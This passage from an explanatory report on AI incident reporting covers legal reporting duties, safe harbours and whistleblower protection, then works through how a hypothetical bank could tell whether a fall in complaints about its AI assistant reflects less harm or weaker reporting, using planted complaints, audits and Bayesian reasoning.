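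This would put duties on many small companies with little experience of investigating AI incidents. The model's developer, the company that adapted it and the company that deployed it could also each report the same event. An AI authority would need either to stop requiring duplicate reports, as the US road-safety regulator generally has for crashes, or to match them using a shared incident number.

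Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and suggest building infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. California's SB 53 already does part of this by requiring a reporting mechanism that the public can also use. If a member of the public reported an incident that a company had not reported, the state would have direct evidence of underreporting.

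### Safe harbours

A candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when, as Hoefer points out. GovAI therefore recommends trials of "safe harbours", which limit the legal consequences for those who report early and honestly.

The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot or air traffic controller who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which does not regulate aviation. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the report. If the pilot reports within 10 days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

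Existing AI laws offer much less. The EU's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts reports from public records requests. Neither guarantees that a company that reports will avoid a fine or a lawsuit.

Aviation's safe harbour protects individuals who might lose their licence, but an AI company could use a similar one to escape responsibility for a product it had rushed to market. People harmed by the product might also find it harder to obtain evidence. A narrower safe harbour could cover only near misses, or protect the report itself while letting victims sue using other records.

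Any safe harbour would make counts harder to compare over time. Reports would probably rise when the protection began and could fall again if a court later weakened it, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

### Protection for employees who report

Employees can tell authorities about incidents that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the Governor of California (2025). Its main protections apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers an incident might not qualify. A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (2025) describes the EU AI Office's reporting tool for whistleblowers.

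No one seems to have studied yet whether these measures have led to more reports of AI incidents. In the surveys, health workers cited not knowing what to report more often than fear of a lawsuit, so legal protection would probably help with only part of the problem. Employees of AI companies may have more to fear, since they could lose their jobs or valuable company shares.

According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. The list does not include whistleblowers, although some may have helped behind the scenes. Whistleblower protection also cannot reveal an incident that no employee has noticed.

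### No duty to test the channel

None of these laws requires a company to test its reporting channel, whether by sending a canary report, planting test cases or comparing its incident log with an independent count. A company's channel could be broken for months, and the company would still meet SB 53's reporting deadline if nobody there discovered an incident during that time.

A few provisions partly address whether reporting channels work. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for reporting serious incidents, but a written procedure may still fail in practice. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to those who use it. An employee who gets no update has reason to suspect that the report was lost, but this can reveal a fault only after someone has reported a real concern. The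 voluntary federal practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs, which would help investigators reconstruct an incident but would not show whether anyone had reported it.

The EU could add a test without passing a new law. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and could use it to recommend canary checks and seeded tests. The July amendments also allow the AI Office to inspect some companies' premises and copy their records. If the Office compared a random sample of those records with the reports it had received, it could estimate how many incidents a company had failed to report.

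## What should a deployer do when reports fall?

A deployer should check a fall in reports before treating it as good news, because managers who have worked for an improvement are quick to believe it has happened. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway track, recorded a falling accident rate in the late 2000s. Its directors credited new protective equipment, better working practices and safety league tables. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, estimated in its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) that two of the company's divisions had left 500 to 600 injuries unreported over five years. That was 37% to 42% of the injuries in those divisions that kept someone from normal work for more than three days.

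Network Rail already had signs of the problem in its own figures. In 2005 it recorded about three lost-time injuries for each major injury, such as a broken bone. By early 2010 it recorded only about one. The regulator mentioned the change in 2008 and 2009, but the directors were convinced that their own measures explained the trend. In 2010 the company briefed its staff again on the reporting rules. Over the next six reporting periods, the share of minor injuries that staff recorded as reportable was 2.7 times as high as a year earlier. RSSB's estimate of the missing injuries assumes a true ratio of about three to one, but British construction firms reported only about two to one, so the number missing could be smaller.

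When Network Rail went back through five years of records, it could add only 76 lost-time injuries because the records lacked detail and it was too late to follow up with the people involved. The invented bank should therefore start its checks in the week it notices the fall from 100 reports to 60, and save the transcripts and complaint records first.

### The order of checks

CDC's *Lesson 6*, part of a US epidemiology course, warns that a rise in reported cases may come from changes in reporting procedures, case definitions, awareness, diagnosis or population size. The bank can check whether similar changes explain its fall in reports, starting with the easiest and quickest checks.

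| Check | Rough time | Result and likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An hour | Conversations fell as much as reports: less use | Publish the rate and claim no improvement |
| Definitions and forms | A day | A rule changed, or a new form appeared | Recount the first month under the new rule; test the new form |
| Pipeline health | A few days | A canary failed or complaint numbers are missing: technical fault | Repair it, recover lost complaints and correct the count |
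| Planted complaints | Two weeks | Far fewer than 90% arrive: losses between the form and the log | Trace the missing ones by route, language and reviewer |
| Random audit | Several weeks | Harm fell: real improvement. Harm held steady: weaker capture | If harm held steady, find out why people did not report it |
| Contact with users and staff | Several weeks | People noticed harm but stayed silent | Remove the obstacle or the pressure |

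The bank can run these checks at the same time. Calling the head of the call centre takes ten minutes, so the bank could do that on the first day.

**Exposure.** The bank also has to check that it still counts conversations in the same way. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) describes an English hospital trust whose ratio of actual to predicted deaths rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Actual deaths had held steady, but predicted deaths had fallen, probably because staff at one hospital were recording fewer of each patient's other illnesses, which made patients look healthier than they were. The bank's rate could similarly fall without any drop in harm if a new app counted every reopened chat as another conversation.

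**Definitions.** People can change how they apply a rule while its wording stays the same. Some Network Rail managers did not report an injury if the worker returned on light duties, although the rules required them to. To look for such a change, the bank can take 20 complaints that reviewers accepted in the first month, hide the dates, and ask the reviewers to judge them again.

An early check may explain only part of the fall. Suppose conversations dropped by 10% and a new rule excludes 10% of the old reports. The bank should then expect 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 reports, which leaves 21 missing reports to explain instead of 40. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance in about one in 15 comparisons.

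The random audit gives the bank a list of customers who received harmful answers. Staff can call them, correct the mistake, and ask whether they noticed it and, if so, why they did not complain. This is far more efficient than surveying thousands of customers the assistant never harmed.

Questions to staff should test whether they know how to file a report. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 41.6% of nurses could describe their institution's reporting procedure only vaguely. Knowledge of the procedure was strongly associated with underreporting, but recent training was not. The bank will therefore learn more by watching a call-centre worker log a sample complaint than by asking who attended training.

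Some staff will not tell their own manager that they are afraid to report. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses, and fear was one of the reasons. RSSB guaranteed confidentiality to the people it interviewed, and some described a "culture of fear" among contractors.

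### Weighing the evidence

After the first few checks, the bank may still have several possible explanations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after a new result:

probability after = (probability before × chance of the result if that cause is true) / (sum of the same product for every cause)

Suppose use and rules have not changed and every canary arrived. A technical fault could still affect only real complaints, for example if a spam filter exempts the test account. The bank starts with a 40% probability of a real improvement, 30% of a technical fault and 30% of user silence. With a technical fault, only 54% of complaints would reach the log, while with either of the other two causes, the usual 90% would.

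The bank plants 40 complaints, and 22 arrive. The chance of exactly 22 arriving is 12.5% if the channel passes 54% of complaints, and about 1 in 90 million if it passes 90%. Multiplying the prior probability of a fault by the chance of this result gives 0.30 × 0.125 = 0.0375. The same products for the other two causes add up to less than 0.00000001, so the probability of a fault rises above 99.999%.

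Now suppose that 36 arrive instead. The chance of exactly 36 is 20.6% in a channel that passes 90%, and about 1 in a million in one that passes 54%:

- real improvement: 0.40 × 0.206 = 0.082
- user silence: 0.30 × 0.206 = 0.062
- technical fault: 0.30 × 0.00000095 = 0.0000003

Dividing each product by their total, 0.144, gives 57% for improvement, 43% for silence and almost nothing for a fault. Improvement is still four-thirds as likely as silence, as it was before the test, because the channel works in both cases and planted complaints can't distinguish them. The probability of improvement rose from 40% to 57% only because the test nearly ruled out a fault.

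A random audit can distinguish a fall in harm from a broken reporting channel. Suppose staff read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from the second month, which takes about 330 hours, and find 12 harmful answers. They would expect 12 if harm had fallen by 40%, and 20 if it had not fallen. The chance of finding exactly 12 is 11.4% in the first case and 1.8% in the second, so this result raises the probability of an improvement to 90%.

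| | Start | After 22 of 40 arrive | After 36 of 40 arrive | After 36 of 40, then 12 harmful answers in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 40% | Under 0.001% | 57% | 90% |
| Technical fault | 30% | Over 99.999% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| User silence | 30% | Under 0.001% | 43% | 10% |

If the audit had found 16 harmful answers, the probability of improvement would have been 53%, and the bank would have learned almost nothing. The calculation also assumes the harm rate is either 0.12% or 0.2%, although it could be in between. To measure the change without that assumption, the bank needs the larger audit of about 39,000 conversations in each month.

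The starting probabilities depend on judgement. A manager who began with 80% for improvement and 10% for each alternative would put improvement at 89% after 36 of the 40 complaints arrived, although the test gave no reason to prefer improvement to silence. Someone with no stake in the result should write down the starting probabilities before the test.

The 99.999% figure is also too high, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the test was badly run. Reviewers may have recognised clumsy fakes and rejected them. The bank should find out what happened to the 18 missing complaints before it concludes that the software is at fault.

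### Two changes in the same week

Suppose the bank corrects the assistant's fee table and introduces a new complaint form in the same week, and reports then fall from 100 to 60. The correction could have reduced harm by 40%, or the form could have reduced the capture rate by 40%. A combination is also possible, since a 25% fall in harm and a 20% fall in the capture rate would leave 100 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 reports.

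Anthropic has twice had trouble telling overlapping faults apart, though in both cases complaints had increased. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes reports of worse answers from Claude in August 2025 that were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. The reports turned out to have three separate causes. In spring 2026, three more changes overlapped, including a bug that made Claude seem forgetful and an instruction to write less. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic says that neither its own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

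Anthropic then decided to have more employees use the exact public version of the product, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The bank's testers should likewise use the customers' app, since an internal version may lack the new form.

The simplest way to avoid the confusion is to stagger the releases. The bank should correct the fee table for everyone at once, since a delay would leave some customers with wrong fees. It should then introduce the form a month or more later. If engineers have to release the correction gradually, the bank can compare customers who have it with those still waiting.

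A deployer can also keep the old form alongside the new one and randomly assign customers to each. Everyone uses the same assistant, so a lasting difference in complaints per conversation must come from the forms. Customers shouldn't choose their own form, because those who prefer the old one may also differ in how readily they complain.

This comparison is slow when complaints are rare. If the correction reduced harm by 25% and the new form lost 20% of complaints, the log would receive about 38 reports a month through the old form and 30 through the new one. The bank would need nine or ten months to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A form that lost every complaint would stand out within about a week.

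If the bank is replacing the ticket system behind the form, it can get an answer much sooner by sending every complaint to both the old and new systems. If a complaint number appears in only one system, the other has lost that complaint. Random variation in the number of complaints doesn't affect this comparison.

### Incentives to report less

A bonus for keeping the log below 70 incidents a month would reward the assistant's managers for making it safer, but also for making the complaint form harder to find.

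Evidence is mixed on whether workplace safety reward schemes discourage reporting. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes rewards for low injury rates from rewards for behaviour, such as suggesting a safety improvement. Of the six studies it found of such schemes, only two examined reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' perceptions of how often people reported. Several experts told GAO that rewards for low rates may discourage reporting, especially if a whole team loses its reward after one injury.

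The evidence against punishment is stronger. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentices for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Of the 70 whose employers disciplined injured workers, 24% said that injuries on their site were reported all or most of the time, compared with 48% of the others. Reporting was slightly more common where individuals or crews received rewards for low injury numbers. These sites may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that rewards encourage reporting, but it also doesn't support the idea that every reward suppresses it.

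Maintenance managers and contractors at Network Rail were under pressure to keep reported accidents low. Managers wanted to stay out of the bottom ten of the league table, and those whose teams had a reportable accident had to travel to London to discuss it with a director. Contractors feared losing work if their accident rates exceeded a target. RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers told anyone to hide injuries. Bonuses depended only indirectly on the accident rate, and RSSB did not consider them a significant cause of the missing reports. It advised Network Rail to keep measuring accident rates but to stop using them as targets and to remove their links to bonuses.

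Scrapping one bonus is unlikely to be enough if staff still expect to get into trouble for reporting. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites a study in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate. Even where the climate was good, 47% went unreported.

Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs* describes a 2018 memo in which OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, allowed employers to reward low injury rates as long as they don't run the rewards in a way that discourages reporting. The bank should still avoid such rewards, since it can't easily tell when one has begun to discourage reports. It could instead reward staff for results they can't achieve by withholding reports, such as logging a high share of planted complaints or having a low harm rate when another department audits them. Rewarding a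 high number of reports would encourage staff to log trivial ones.

### Who should run the checks?

The checks should be run by someone who gains nothing from a low count and does not manage the assistant or the complaint team. In a bank, that could be the internal audit department. They should investigate every month in which the number of reports falls outside the control chart's limits, whether it is too high or too low. Members of RSSB's review panel observed that Network Rail's directors were more receptive to good news than to bad. Applying a fixed rule to both rises and falls would prevent managers from questioning only the bad months.

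An outside reviewer can also grade the data. Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013) gave Network Rail's figures on workers' noise exposure a grade of D6, well short of the regulator's target of B3. The bank could print such a grade beside its incident count.

Publishing the count would let outsiders spot problems that managers overlook, as the rail regulator did, and make it harder to change a definition quietly. But a public number can become a target, and newspapers might rank banks by it, so the bank with the best reporting channel could look the most dangerous. These objections apply mainly to a bare total, so the bank should publish the count with the number of conversations, the reporting rule and the latest result from planted complaints. This would help readers tell a low harm rate from a weak channel.

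### Two model statements

If the audit supports it, the bank could claim an improvement in its safety report like this:

> Harmful answers fell by about 40% between March and April (95% interval 13% to 58%). Auditors found 78 in a random sample of 39,000 conversations from March and 47 in a sample of the same size from April. They did not know which month each conversation came from. Logged complaints fell from 100 to 60. In each month, 36 of 40 test complaints reached the log.

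To publish this statement, the bank needs:

- complete transcript archives for both months, from which it can draw random samples
- one definition of harm, which the auditors applied to both months
- figures showing whether the number or subjects of conversations changed
- results from planted complaints in both months, which requires a testing programme that began before the fall.

Only the audit supports the claim that harm fell; the test complaints help explain the log. Neither shows that a particular safety measure caused the improvement. To show that, the bank would need to compare customers with and without the measure, or at least have evidence that nothing else changed.

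Without an audit, the bank could write:

> The incident log recorded 60 complaints in April, down from 100 in March. The cause is unknown. Usage and the reporting rules did not change. A large technical fault is unlikely because 36 of 40 test complaints reached the log. The assistant may have given fewer harmful answers, or fewer affected customers may have complained. Internal audit will publish a review of conversations by 30 June.

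The bank should also support this statement with usage figures, a dated record of rules and forms, and the result of the planted complaints, and name the person responsible for the next check. Otherwise "the cause is unknown" could just mean that nobody looked. The bank should write "logged complaints fell" rather than "incidents fell", since it has counted only the complaints.

### Deployers with few reports

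A firm with 20,000 conversations a month and the same rates as the bank would give 40 harmful answers and log two reports each month. It can learn very little from its monthly total. Even a drop from five reports in one quarter to none in the next could be chance, since five reports spread randomly over two quarters would all fall in the same quarter one time in 16.

Such a firm can still count conversations, keep a dated list of changes, save transcripts and send a daily canary. After each change to the form, it can also plant five complaints, which is enough to detect a complete failure.

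The firm may also be able to run an independent count. An AI reviewer with the same error rates as the bank's would mark about 700 conversations a quarter, which one person could check in about 24 hours of work. If harm fell by 40% from one quarter to the next, that person would confirm about 108 harmful answers in the first quarter and 65 in the second. The difference is 3.3 standard errors, so the firm could detect the improvement, which its six reports a quarter are too few to show.

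A deployer of any size should not draw a conclusion from a fall in reports if it doesn't know how much use changed, or if it replaced the reporting form without running the old and new forms together for a time and has no transcripts to audit. It also should not draw one if the fall is within ordinary variation and it has no other evidence. A small firm in that position could write, "We received two reports this quarter and six last quarter, which are too few to compare."
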